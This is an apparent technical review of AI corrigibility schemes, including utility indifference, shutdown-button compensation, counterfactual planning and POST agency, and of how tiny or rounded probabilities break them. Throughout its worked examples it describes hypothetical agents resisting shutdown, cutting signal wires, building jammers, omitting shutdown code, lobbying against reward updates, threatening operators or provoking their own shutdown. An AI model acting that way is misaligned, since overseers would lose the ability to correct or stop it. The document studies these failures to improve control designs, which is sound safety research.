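# AI safety proposals that depend on astronomically small probabilities

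## Tiny probabilities in an agent's calculations, and four ways to get them wrong

Some proposals for keeping an AI system under human control depend on how the system handles events that will almost certainly never happen. In one such proposal, a shutdown signal fails once in 10^100 attempts, roughly the chance of 332 heads in a row from a fair coin. The designers give the agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) goals under which only that one case matters. The agent expects the signal to get through, but it plans for the world in which the signal is lost, so it gains nothing by cutting the wire. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist shutdown or modification. The failing signal is an attempt to secure that cooperation through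 the agent's own calculations. Proposals for question-answering systems, for agents that may suspect they are in a simulation, and for safety limits computed from learned models also depend on tiny probabilities.

If the agent's model of the world puts the chance of failure at exactly zero, the only case that was meant to steer the agent no longer affects its calculation. Every action then scores the same, and the agent's choice depends on how its programmers happened to break ties. In some versions of the scheme, the calculation also divides by zero. In *Utility indifference*, an early paper on such schemes, Armstrong (2010) warned that if the AI works out in advance that one of two outcomes cannot happen, the correction to its goals may become zero divided by zero. Armstrong advised tying the scheme to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant.

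### Expected utility and conditional probability

An agent of this kind gives each possible outcome of an action a number, its utility. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth −20 has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to produce an outcome worth 5.

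A very small probability can still decide which action an agent chooses. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. This agent will bet on tails at any odds, because its bets only make a difference when the coin lands tails. They call this "effective disbelief". The agent gives heads its usual probability but behaves as if heads could never happen. Let p be the probability of tails, c the fixed reward and u(a) the utility of action a if the coin lands tails. The expected utility of a is then (1 − p)c + p·u(a), and the difference between two actions a and b is p(u(a) − u(b)). If u(a) is 8 and u(b) is 3, the difference is 2.5 for a fair coin and 5 × 10^-100 for a coin that lands tails with probability 10^-100. An exact calculation picks a in both cases.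 If p = 0, the two actions have equal expected utility.

To calculate u(a), the agent has to predict what the world would be like if the rare event happened, which requires conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B). With a fair die, the chance of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The formula also works for extremely small probabilities. If the signal fails with probability 10^-100, and the probability that it fails and the operators notice within the hour is 3 × 10^-101, then the chance that they notice, given a failure, is 0.3, which the agent can easily use in planning. But if the agent has stored both small probabilities as 0, it gets 0/0, which is undefined.

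Philosophers studied this problem long before it came up in AI design. Suppose someone has no idea how biased a coin is and spreads her belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Her probability that the bias is exactly 0.5 is then 0, because a single point has no length. Her probability of heads given that the coin is fair should still be 0.5, but the usual formula can't produce that answer because it would divide by 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes three repairs. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi took conditional probabilities as basic and derived the others from them. Another approach replaces the 0 with an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Andrey Kolmogorov approached the zero-probability event through a series of ever narrower events with positive probability, but different series can give different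 answers. None of these repairs helps a program that has already discarded the two numbers it needs to divide. Popper's approach does suggest another design, though, in which the agent uses its model to work out directly what would follow if the signal failed, without any division.

### Why zero stays zero

Conditional probability is also the standard rule for learning. When the agent receives evidence E, it discards every possibility that E rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Its new probability for A is therefore its old probability for A given E. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example using odds. Someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell rings with a probability of 20% if the face is 1 and 10% if it is any other face. The odds of a 1 start at 1:5. The bell rings, which is twice as likely with a 1, so the odds become 2:5 and the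 probability rises from about 17% to about 29%.

The same multiplication can make a very improbable event likely. Fifty independent pieces of evidence, each a hundred times likelier if the event has happened than if it has not, raise a probability of 10^-100 to about even odds. But no evidence can raise a probability of 0. A and E together can never be more probable than A alone, so if P(A) is 0, the top of the fraction is 0 whatever E is. An agent that assigns probability 0 to a failed signal will therefore keep ruling it out, however much evidence of failure it sees.

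This is one of the reasons for a principle called regularity, which Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, states schematically as "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive." Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, considers four arguments for it and accepts none of them. Two concern learning. One is that an agent should be able to learn anything that might be true, which the usual ratio formula for conditional probability forbids when the thing learned had probability 0. The other is that an agent that starts at 0 is stubborn, for the reason just given. Easwaran answers that both arguments assume the ratio formula. If conditional probabilities are basic, rather than defined by that formula, an agent can learn something that had probability 0, and the probability of a second proposition can then rise from 0 as well. An infinitesimal prior has no advantage over 0 here,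 since it can reach an ordinary size only on evidence that was itself infinitesimally probable.

The other two arguments concern what an agent commits to by giving a possible event A probability 0. The first is that if the agent prices bets by their probability, it will give away a ticket that pays a dollar if A happens. This seems foolish, because the agent might lose the dollar and cannot gain anything. The second is that a possible event deserves more belief than a contradiction, which already has probability 0. Easwaran replies that the agent has a set of possibilities as well as probabilities. A is in that set and the contradiction is not, which can break the tie.

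The case against regularity rests mostly on infinities. A dart thrown at random at a board could land on the central vertical line, but the chance that it does is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, because the line fits inside a strip 1/n of the board's width. The same is true of an endless run of heads. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms wanted to give such events infinitesimal probabilities. Easwaran objects that infinitesimals introduce distinctions that correspond to nothing in anyone's beliefs, and Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends examples in which regularity would require perfectly similar events to have different probabilities. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probability theory can handle the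 cases that do if one chooses a measure that keeps "enough" regularity.

Most of this dispute does not matter for the failing signal. 10^-100 is an ordinary positive number, so the objections from darts and endless tosses do not apply to it. Easwaran's defence of zeros does not help an engineer either. It works for an agent that keeps a list of possibilities alongside its numbers and consults the list when the numbers tie, but a program that only compares expected utilities has no such list.

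### The four errors

Zero is the most obvious way to get a tiny probability wrong, but there are others.

| Error | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to zero | Treats a possible but very unlikely event as having probability exactly 0 | 10^-100 becomes 0 |
| Probability floor | Never goes below some lower limit, by design or by an accident of training | With a floor of 10^-9, events of 10^-20 and 10^-100 both get 10^-9 |
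| Saturation | Treats a probability very close to 1 as exactly 1 | 1 − 10^-20 and 1 − 10^-30 both become 1 |
| Unstable estimate | Changes its answer by orders of magnitude with irrelevant details | 10^-12 in one wording, 10^-30 in another |

A computer rounds a probability to zero whenever it is too small for the number format (underflow), so this error can occur without any bad judgement. A floor of 10^-9 fixes the problem for learning, because evidence can change 10^-9 but not zero, but it distorts ratios. In the earlier example, the operators noticed a failure with probability 3 × 10^-101 divided by 10^-100, or 0.3. With the floor under both numbers, the answer is 1, so the agent plans as if it were certain to be noticed. Unstable estimates can also distort the ratio. If the two numbers come from differently worded questions, the result may be a millionth, or a million, which is not a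 probability.

Saturation means rounding a probability near 1 up to 1. It is the same error as rounding a tiny probability to zero, but it is easier to miss because 0.9999 and 0.99999 look so alike. Yudkowsky uses a logarithmic scale of odds, in decibels, on which these two are at 40 and 50. Moving from one to the other takes as much evidence as moving from 50% to about 91%. An agent that strengthens a wire and so raises its reliability from 1 − 10^-20 to 1 − 10^-30 has made failure ten billion times rarer. If the agent stores both figures as 1, it will calculate that the wire is no more reliable than before.

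### What a mechanism may need from a small number

The harm these errors do depends on how the agent uses the probability. In the coin example, p only has to be above zero, so rounding it to zero breaks the mechanism completely. The size of p cancels out when the agent compares actions, so a floor does no harm. Neither does an estimate that varies between 10^-12 and 10^-30, provided the agent uses the same estimate for every action it compares.

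In other mechanisms, the agent weighs the small probability against something else, so its size matters. Suppose a precaution costs 50 units and removes a 10^-9 chance of losing 10^12 units. The expected loss is 1,000 units, so the precaution is well worth taking. If the agent's estimate slips to 10^-12, the expected loss falls to 1 unit and the agent will skip the precaution. It is therefore not enough for the estimate to be positive. Setting a floor under it can do as much harm as setting it to zero, because the agent may then take costly precautions against things that will not happen.

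Other mechanisms need the agent to describe the world in which the event happens, which is a separate ability from estimating the event's probability. A model could assign a failed signal a probability of exactly 10^-100 and still have no sensible idea what the operators would do next, since nothing in its experience resembles the case. A commenter on *false thermodynamic miracles*, a post by Armstrong about signals that random molecular motion overwrites, worried that once the agent has strong evidence that the miracle did not happen, the hypotheses on which it did may be mostly bizarre ones, such as a demon bent on deceiving the agent, and the agent's behaviour may become erratic. The reply in the thread was that this is a real concern but seems solvable. That may be so, but the agent would need a better picture of the miracle, which a more accurate estimate of its probability would not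 provide.

### When the reasoning is likelier to fail than the device

The demon is an extreme case of a common problem. Any calculation that ends in a number like 10^-100 rests on a theory, a model and some arithmetic, and the chance that one of these is wrong (model error) is usually far larger than that number. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford about a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities of less than 10^-40, which no physical theory is reliable enough to support.

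Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument about it is sound. A safety report estimates only P(X given A). The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the revised estimate is about a thousand times the report's. If the catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

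One in a thousand is not too pessimistic an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also look at a safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10^-9 a year. An error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The argument did have a gap, because it overlooked that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. The estimate was still tiny after the gap was repaired.

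When an argument gives a probability close to zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because the true probability could be much higher than the stated figure but hardly any lower. For less extreme probabilities, an error could just as well mean that the true value is lower. Very small probabilities can sometimes be estimated reliably. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the doubt, and lottery operators correctly calculate odds below one in a million.

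An agent told to plan for a rare event runs into trouble when it considers why the event would happen. Suppose a quantum fluke would block the signal with probability 10^-100, and the probability that someone rigged the device to block it is 10^-9. Either would produce the same lost signal, so if the signal fails, the agent should put the odds that the device was rigged at 10^91 to 1. Even if only one saboteur in a million would have interfered in this particular way, the odds are still 10^85 to 1.

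A probability floor of 10^-9 would be reasonable for "the signal fails" but 91 orders of magnitude too high for "the signal fails through a quantum fluke". If the agent's goals mention only a lost signal, it will spend its effort preparing for a world with a saboteur. A designer who wants it to prepare for the fluke has to specify the fluke in the goals and hope that the agent can distinguish it from other failures in its model.

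## Utility indifference and the rare case in which the shutdown signal fails

The scheme with the failing signal is one of a family of proposals called utility indifference. Armstrong introduced the idea with the example of a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it did anything suspicious. But an AI that valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection would probably leave the explosives alone, even if it still defected, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

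One could try to arrange this by finding the AI's utility for defection and assigning the same utility to destruction. Armstrong pointed out that anyone who could do that would instead set the utility of defection to zero or minus infinity. His proposed correction works even on a utility function that nobody understands, as long as the designers can access it and add terms to it.

### The correction and its proof

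Let X be a chance event. When X = 1, which is almost certain, the shutdown signal gets through. When X = 0, which has probability q, the signal is lost. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and call that set E. It splits into E1, the worlds in which X = 1, and E0, the worlds in which X = 0. The AI's original utility function u gives each world a number. Write U(E0) for the average of u over E0:

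U(E0) = [sum of P(w) × u(w) over the worlds w in E0] / P(E0),

and define U(E1) in the same way. The corrected utility v equals u everywhere except in E1, where

v(w) = u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0).

The AI is indifferent because v has the same average over E1 and E0. The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). The average of v over E0 is also U(E0), since v equals u there. The expected value of v is therefore (1 − q)U(E0) + qU(E0) = U(E0) for every q, and an AI that maximises v gains nothing by changing the odds that the signal gets through. Before X, it ranks plans by how well each would go if the signal were lost.

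An AI could hardly calculate this for each possible history. Armstrong proved that it can group histories it cannot yet tell apart, use one average for each group and refine the figures later. The proof requires X to have the same odds after every history, because otherwise some histories would have different weights in the two averages. Overseers can also use the result as a check, since the corrected averages for X = 1 and X = 0 should match for any class of worlds they can describe, however crudely.

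Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because a capable AI might predict the toss. The odds of X would then vary from one history to the next and reach 0 in some, which leaves U(E0) undefined. Armstrong accepted a coin toss in a chaotic environment as second best.

### Winning the lottery by getting shut down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a variation that has no chance event, only a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. A normal utility function UN applies if nobody has pressed it, and a shutdown utility function US applies if somebody has. Giving shutdown a fixed value does not work. If the value is too low, the agent will pay to keep the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will pay to get it pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so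 that the programmers react. So the design adds a compensation to US that depends on the first action, a:

f(a) = E[UN | not pressed, a] − E[US | pressed, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutdown. The expected utility of a is then E[UN | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent behaves like an ordinary UN-maximiser that is sure nobody will press it.

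That certainty can give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. In an example from the paper, UN is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. An agent that first builds a tiny arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis.

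The calculation is the same for a lottery. Suppose the agent buys a ticket with a one in 100 million chance of winning and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Its planning counts only the worlds in which it has won, so it values the plan as if the jackpot were certain. It almost always ends up shut down with a worthless ticket. People who work on the problem call such a plan an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

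The problem remains even if the weights of the two cases are fixed in advance. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes an agent that always gives a weight of 25% to the case where the button is pressed, whatever the true odds. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent will commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and will then act as if the chance of impact had dropped to 25%.

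The button scheme does not require the agent to reason about a rare event, but it gives the agent a motive to create one. With the lottery device in place, the chance that the button stays unpressed is about 10^-8, and the agent divides by that probability when it values the plan. Imperfect hardware reduces the effect. If the device fails to press the button one time in a million, an unpressed button is a hundred times more likely to result from a broken device than from a winning ticket. The agent then values the plan at about 1% of the jackpot, which is still a million times the ticket's actual expected value.

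The compensation has a second flaw, unrelated to luck. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can gain 1 unit of UN by leaving out the code that makes the machines obey a shutdown command. If someone then presses the button, the runaway machines reduce US by 1,000 units. The compensation rises by 1,001 to keep the two cases equal, so the agent gains 1 unit overall and leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues say a later version of Armstrong's method avoids this problem. The 2010 formula does not seem to, since the correction fully offsets any damage confined to E1.

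Armstrong's chance event blocks the lottery plan, provided that the agent cannot influence it. If the agent ties the button to the ticket, it still plans for the case in which someone presses the button and the signal is lost. But the ticket is no more likely to win when the signal is lost by chance than when it gets through. The agent's overall chance of winning stays at one in 100 million.

This protection weakens as the fluke becomes rarer. Suppose the agent builds a jammer that blocks the signal whenever its ticket wins. If the signal fails 1% of the time anyway, the chance of a win given a lost signal rises only to about one in a million. If the signal fails with probability 10^-100, practically every lost signal is caused by the jammer, and the agent can count on the jackpot again. A designer can rule out jammers by defining X = 0 as the fluke alone, but the agent must then be unable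 to change the probability of the fluke itself, even by as little as 10^-90.

### A bet that the agent will lose

Even when nobody can influence whether the signal fails, the agent acts as if it had the odds wrong. Soares and colleagues mention in passing that Armstrong's version still leads to bad gambles. For example, suppose the signal gets through with probability 1 − 10^-100. The agent offers a businessperson a bet and promises to make sure that someone presses its button. If the signal then gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns. If the signal is lost, the businessperson will hand over ten times as much. The businessperson is happy to accept, being almost certain to win. The agent wants the bet too, because its choice depends only on the case in which the signal is lost and it collects, but it will almost certainly lose everything.

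The bet's effect on the agent's incentives may be a bigger worry than the lost money. The agent's effective odds differ from everyone else's only after someone has pressed the button, so the bet gives it a reason to get the button pressed, which indifference was supposed to prevent.

A cleverer formula will not remove all such bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two reasonable-looking conditions conflict. The betting condition is that if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The indifference condition is that the agent should prefer one action to another if it is better both when the event happens and when it does not, regardless of how the two actions affect the event's probability. In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent sends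 a courier to one of them with a bet on the winner. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits, and he is such an eloquent pacifist that this country will probably surrender.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
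| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the betting condition favours a bet on Southland over a bet on Northland, 0.8 to 0.1. But sending the Southland bet to Southland pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so the indifference condition favours sending it there. Once the courier is going to Southland, the betting condition favours a bet on Northland, and the indifference condition favours sending that bet to Northland. This is the option the agent started with, so its preferences are circular. The same construction works for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

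An indifferent agent with consistent preferences will therefore take some bad bets, and the designer can only try to limit which ones. The losses have no limit in the scheme of Soares and colleagues. Their agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the shutdown button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is, no matter how likely the button is to be pressed.

One reader of the proof replied that nobody should want the betting condition in full. An AI tasked with raising human intelligence could do slow, careful research or release a virus that raises intelligence but also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, the betting condition favours the virus. This objection seems right and makes the impossibility result less alarming, though it doesn't help an agent that has just signed away its assets.

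### What rounding and floors do to the compensation

The bets are a problem even for an agent with perfect arithmetic. To see what imperfect arithmetic adds, take some invented numbers. If the signal gets through, the agent achieves nothing, so U(E1) = 0. If the signal is lost, the agent carries on with its work, and U(E0) = 100. The probability of E0 is 10^-100. Computed exactly,

U(E0) = (10^-100 × 100) / 10^-100 = 100,

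and the corrected utility in E1 is 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. If cutting the wire costs 1 unit of effort, the agent gets 99 by cutting it and 100 by leaving it alone.

If the agent's model rounds P(E0) to zero, the fraction becomes (0 × 100)/0. If the program treats an undefined average as 0, the compensation disappears and the agent will sacrifice up to 100 units to stop the signal.

A probability floor does something less obvious. Suppose a learned model never gives a lost signal a probability below 10^-8. The model has no good picture of the fluke, so it spreads the extra probability over unrelated worlds that it loosely associates with missing signals, such as power cuts and broken aerials. Say these are worth 50 on average. Then

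U(E0) = (10^-100 × 100 + 10^-8 × 50) / (10^-100 + 10^-8) ≈ 50.

The compensation is now about 50, but it should be 100. Whether this shortfall restores an incentive to interfere depends on what the designers count as X = 0.

Suppose any lost signal counts, including one that the agent itself has blocked. Once the agent has cut the wire, the signal is almost certain to be lost, so the stray 10^-8 probability hardly matters, and the model correctly assigns the result a value of 100. If the agent leaves the wire alone, the signal arrives and the agent gets 50. It will therefore cut the wire whenever doing so loses it less than 50 in utility. If the stray worlds had been worth 150, the agent would have valued shutdown too highly and would have had a reason to provoke the operators into sending the signal.

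If only the fluke counts as X = 0, cutting the wire does not change the odds of X = 0. In the model, E0 covers the same stray worlds whether or not the agent cuts the wire, so both plans score about 50. Because cutting takes effort, the agent leaves the wire alone. This keeps the shutdown signal safe, but the agent now spends its time preparing for power cuts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the correction to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. The fluke-only case shows why, since an error that affects every option equally cancels out. The floor causes trouble in the other case because its effect vanishes once the agent makes the event likely.

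Armstrong's proof does not require q to be as small as 10^-100, and a larger value would make most of these errors unlikely. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the rare event happens 1% of the time. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it simply maximises its reward, it gives everybody a wristband. One remedy makes the reward for serving a customer depend only on the cases in which a human has checked that customer's ID, which is the rare event. This works as long as the robot can never be sure that a particular customer went unchecked. If it were sure, it would assign zero probability to a check, and its reward for serving that customer would be the same whatever it did.

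A learned model can estimate a probability of 1% from experience, but not one of 10^-100. However, using 1% means that the shutdown signal fails one time in a hundred. One failure in a million might be a sensible compromise, since ordinary hardware faults may well stop the signal more often than that.

### Setting X by hand

Setting X = 0 directly in the agent's model protects against rounding better than a larger q does. If X is independent of everything that came before it and its odds are known, the agent can skip the division and predict what follows from X = 0. Every world in E0 carries the same factor q, which cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the answer is right even if the program stores q as 0.

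This also deals with the saboteur problem. An agent that sets X = 0 directly doesn't infer a cause for the lost signal, so it has no reason to plan for a world in which somebody rigged the device.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) review causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's proposal to apply the same idea to the shutdown instruction itself. The agent evaluates its plans as if the instruction were fixed independently of them, so it gains nothing by influencing the instruction. Unlike the agents of Soares and colleagues, it also has reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building machines that would ignore the command. Carey and Everitt find that it still has no incentive to keep its human overseer properly informed.

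Setting X = 0 removes the division, but other model errors remain. The agent still has to predict what a lost signal would lead to. If its model values the resulting world at 50 when the true figure is 100, the compensation is as wrong as it was with the floor. And if X is not independent, the altered model contains a coincidence. Arbital's article on a related proposal by Taylor and Chris Olah suggests that an agent that treats the button press as uncaused may give the actual world a probability of 0, or close to it. For example, if smoke fills the laboratory and the operators run for the button, the smoke and the press are unrelated in a model where nothing causes the press. An agent that learns from such a model may draw strange conclusions from both.

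If the agent can set X = 0 directly, the physical fluke is no longer needed. The designers can use the most reliable signal they can build and represent its failure only in the model.

### Planning in an altered model

Armstrong and O'Rourke had already described a form of compensation that doesn't depend on a rare event. When an agent switches from an old reward function to a new one, it receives the best total it could have expected under the old function minus the total it now expects under the new one. Both figures are unconditional forecasts from the present situation. They noted that an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting the compensation from its own code, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggested cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the compensation.

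Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, built an agent around a compensation of this kind, which he called a balancing term. People can upload a new reward function through an input terminal at any time. In one simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, the public turns against petrol and uploads a function in which a petrol car is worth −2. The agent can make 10 cars a step, or make 9 and use the rest of its resources to lobby for a delay. Without the balancing term it lobbies, and effective enough lobbying prevents the change altogether. With the term it never lobbies. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the remaining 19 steps would have earned 380 with petrol cars and will earn 190 with electric cars, so the agent receives the difference of 190 when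 the change arrives.

Holtman proved that such an agent always takes the action it would take if its reward function were never going to change. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets the same behaviour without compensation by building that assumption into the model. The agent keeps two models. One represents the real world, which it learns from and in which pressing the stop button stops it. The other represents a planning world, in which people may press the button but the agent carries on regardless. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Blocking the button would gain it nothing in the planning world, so it has no direct reason to block the real one.

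Holtman's example of what can go wrong without this separation uses an enormous number instead of a tiny one. An agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its terminal to upload a reward function that pays 10^10000 per step. It will choose the upload, and it will fight anyone in its way even if it has only a 1% chance of winning. Even a 10^-100 chance would be enough, since the expected reward would still be 10^9900 per step. In the altered planning world, future uploads have no effect on the reward, so the agent makes paperclips.

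None of the four errors with tiny probabilities affects the central mechanism here, because the agent doesn't need to believe that the button will fail or estimate how often it might. The mechanism does need a model in which the button's effect is a separate part that an engineer can remove. Holtman provides one by splitting the state of the world into the terminal's signal and everything else. A large neural network trained to predict text or video does not come with such a part, and finding one inside it may be hard.

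The altered world also creates new problems. People in it behave as the model predicts, but they have no working button, and in one of Holtman's simulations they physically attack the agent for that reason. The agent may also find that it can get more paperclips by threatening people, and that threats work better if it first blocks the way to the button. It may take the terminal apart for scrap metal, because its indifference to the signal does not extend to the hardware that carries it. Holtman suggests practical remedies, such as placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal. He also expects designers to add several independent safeguards, since none of them can reduce the risk to zero.

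The agent's misplaced confidence also remains. It can correctly predict that someone will press the button, because that happens in the planning world too, but it is wrong about what happens next. It will begin a job that is dangerous to leave half finished, assuming it will be able to finish.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats indifference as an unsolved problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Soares and colleagues for the view that nobody has yet shown how to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction. It also discusses a method by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong that changes how an agent learns so that repeated interruptions do not distort what it learns. The method's guarantee holds only for particular learning algorithms and only in the limit of long training.

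*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) comes closest to reviving utility indifference, with a method that converts any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper describes the method as an improvement on Holtman's balancing term. It works for an agent that is aware of its own existence and for systems that learn without an explicit model of the world. That would remove the need to find the button's representation inside a neural network.

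*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces indifference with a separate reward of 1 if the shutdown button works and 0 if it does not, and ranks safety rewards like this one above the task. The agent needs no compensation because it is rewarded for keeping the button working. But if the ranking is strict, tiny probabilities matter again. The agent must prefer an action that leaves the button working with probability 1 − 10^-20 to one that leaves it working with probability 1 − 10^-19, however much better the second is for the task. A model cannot estimate such small differences, so noise in its estimates may determine what the agent does. A model that saturates and stores both probabilities as 1 would behave better here, because the agent would then choose the action that is better for the task.

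The philosopher Elliott Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem says that an agent should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Under this relaxed requirement, a scheme based on compensation would no longer need the compensation to be exact. In the example with the wire, the agent cuts the wire if the compensation is 50 but not if it is 150. A designer could therefore overcompensate the agent on purpose and stop worrying about the precise value of worlds that almost never occur. The overcompensated agent would still have a motive to frighten its operators into shutting it down, and the argument for relaxing the requirement, which concerns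 catastrophes, gives no reason to welcome that.

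## Shutdownable agents that must give every shutdown time some probability

Thornley's own answer to the shutdown problem doesn't use compensation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when their operators shut them down. A trajectory is an agent's life up to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before the shutdown signal arrives. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

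"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and it has no preference if it picks at random. Suppose an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. If shutdown comes after one step either way, it will always take $3 over $2. If the choice is between $3 with shutdown after one step and $5 with shutdown after two, it picks at random. It would still pick at random if the $3 became $4. An agent that was exactly indifferent between the original options would take the $4, so this agent lacks a preference without being indifferent.

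### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent in the real world never knows when its operators will shut it down, so it has to choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, whatever the sizes of those probabilities. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one where those chances are 90% and 10%, but not with one that is certain to have length 1. Under the extended condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), the agent has no preference between any two lotteries that are not same-length.

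If two lotteries have no lengths in common, POSL follows easily. An agent that prefers one lottery to another should prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second, and POST rules that out when the results differ in length. The case is harder when the lotteries share only some lengths, because comparing them by their same-length results can lead to cyclic preferences. In the table below, A gives $3 and one step for certain, while B gives either $2 and one step or $5 and two steps. A looks better by this reasoning, because it gives more money when the lengths match and the agent has no preference when they differ.

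| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one step | $3, one step | $3, one step |
| B | $2, one step | $2, one step | $5, two steps |
| C | $1, one step | $4, two steps | $4, two steps |
| D | $3, two steps | $3, two steps | $3, two steps |
| E | $5, one step | $2, two steps | $2, two steps |
| F | $4, one step | $4, one step | $1, two steps |

The three cases are equally likely. Each lottery beats the next in two of them and differs from it in length in the third, and F beats A in the same way, so preferring the winner of each pair would form a circle. Thornley assumes that a competent agent's preferences don't run in circles, and that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have these ones. On these assumptions, a competent agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Requiring the lengths to match in 99% of cases,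 or 99.9999%, does not avoid this conclusion, because a table with more cases produces a longer circle.

### Why the agent does not pay to keep running

Thornley expects competent agents to follow a rule he calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Under this rule, an agent that has no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no preference between ice cream flavours won't pay a dollar to bias a wheel that decides the flavour of a free cone. Combined with POSL, the rule implies a condition called Neutrality. If an agent comparing two same-length lotteries prefers the first given some length, and likes it at least as well as the second given every other length, it always chooses the first. Thornley based an earlier version of the proposal, in the post *The Shutdown Problem*, on a similar condition called Timestep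 Dominance.

Thornley's main example is an agent that has come to care only about paperclips and learns that its operators want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip in the first step.

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

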